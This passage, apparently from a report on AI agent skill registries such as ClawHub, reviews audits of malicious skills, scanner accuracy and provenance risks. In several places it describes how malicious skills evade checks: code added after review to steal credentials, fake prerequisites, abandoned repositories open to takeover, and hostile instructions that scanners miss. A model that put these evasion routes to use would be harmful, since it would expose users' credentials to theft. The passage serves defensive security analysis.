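Running the skill in an isolated environment with fake passwords, and recording what it does with them, gives more direct evidence. Koc and colleagues consider this the most accurate way to assess risk, but expensive for a whole registry. None of ClawHub's three scanners fully observes a running skill. A trial run also misses any behavior that doesn't occur during the run.

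A digital signature shows who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the publisher is honest or competent. ClawHub's developers had proposed signatures but not yet introduced them when Koc and colleagues wrote.

Provenance, the record of where a skill came from and who has changed it, matters most when a registry only links to files hosted elsewhere. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that depended on seven abandoned GitHub repositories, which a stranger could have taken over. One of these skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent takeovers and alerted the registries. ClawHub reduces the risk by distributing the files itself.

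A skill can also become harmful after it passes its first check. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, so a high download count is poor evidence that a skill is safe.

User ratings offer little more protection. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub's listings had no stars or comments. A user who got the right tickets might also recommend a skill without knowing that it had copied their passwords.

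### How many skills are malicious

In one of the most careful large audits, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in January 2026. They searched the code for suspicious patterns and used a language model to review the instructions, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate several times in an isolated container with fake credentials.

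During these runs, 762 skills did something suspicious. Two researchers independently examined the code and the recorded behaviour, and counted a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably so. They confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of the collection. One actor was responsible for 54.1% of them. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. Liu and colleagues treat the removals as independent confirmation, but a registry has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have called malicious.

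The 0.16% is a lower bound. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If the same share applies to all 4,130, there were about 80 more attacks, which would raise the rate to about 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that was not triggered during the trial, and the paper doesn't give the share of these that were harmful. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that passed the first stage.

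*MalSkills* (2026) reports a similar rate. Its detector flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven registries, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious (0.27%). Of the confirmed skills, 262 were in three registries that already had security checks.

Estimates from ClawHub's early months were much higher. Koi found 341 malicious skills, 12% of those it examined, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco figure of roughly 20%. One campaign could dominate ClawHub while it was small, so these rates don't describe skills in general.

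The share of risky skills is higher. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found potentially risky patterns in 26.1% of skills. Among the 67,453 skills that Koc and colleagues examined, ClawHub's automatic review labelled 37.8% suspicious and only 0.3% malicious. "Suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it, perhaps because it has broad powers or doesn't disclose them clearly. "Malicious" doesn't always mean that a skill attacks its user. ClawHub gave this label to a browser tool that openly promoted ways to get around websites' bot defences.

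Because malicious skills are rare, most warnings from even a good scanner would be false alarms. Suppose 160 of 100,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 152 malicious skills and 998 harmless ones, so about 87% of its warnings would be wrong.

Holzbauer and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by examining the software project around each skill. For 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged, a language model compared the skill with excerpts from its GitHub repository, and only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two researchers checked 18 flagged repositories and judged all of them benign, but with a sample that small, up to about 15% of such repositories could still be suspicious (95% confidence bound). Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled attacker could make a whole repository look harmless.

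### How often scanners are wrong

ClawHub's three scanners rarely all flag the same skill. Koc and colleagues found that 35,600 skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 468 by all three. This is partly because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal looks for known malware, another scanner looks for dangerous patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses whether the instructions give an agent risky powers. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub labelled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. ClawHub used other information, such as the skills' origin, to identify the 50 that no scanner had flagged.

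We can't tell from these figures which scanner is most accurate, because ClawHub's verdict depends partly on the scanners' results. Xiong and Zhang therefore compared the scanners' results with human judgement. They sampled 180 skills from a set of 276 whose archived files exactly matched the scanned versions. Two people with experience in software security labelled the sample without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 of the 180 had a definite problem that called for human review, which is a broader category than malicious skills.

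| Scanner | Flags that were right (precision) | Problem skills found (sensitivity) | Acceptable skills passed (specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67.4% | 61.1% | 81.3% |
| Static analysis (code and text patterns) | 74.8% | 21.7% | 95.4% |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% | 25.1% | 84.5% |

People found a problem in about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. Combining the three scanners would help little. The published figures imply that counting a skill as flagged if any scanner flags it would catch about 65% of the problem skills, compared with 61% for the language model alone, and would pass only about 69% of the acceptable ones. These rates apply to the 276 skills and may differ for the rest of ClawHub.

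Tests on known malicious skills can also make scanners look better than they are. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories and found that 86.3% relied on a fake prerequisite. A scanner that recognises only this trick could score well on the collection but miss attacks that work differently.

### What a clean result leaves open

Scanners, language models and sometimes security experts check shared skills against general rules about harm. They examine the text and code of one version of a skill, and occasionally its behaviour in a trial. They may miss hostile instructions they don't recognise, changes made after the check, and harm that arises only when an agent combines several skills.

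These checks also don't show whether a skill does what its user wants. A ticket skill could declare all its permissions, carry a valid signature and contact only the ticket agency, yet still book the wrong night or accept a $4,000 service charge. Scans in a private service such as Zep's have the same limitation. Users therefore need separate evidence that a skill is useful.

Screening is likely to fail when registries leave uncertain cases to users. If ClawHub put a warning on every skill it labelled suspicious, more than a third of its listings would have one. Many of those warnings would be about powers the skill legitimately needs, so users could develop approval fatigue here too.
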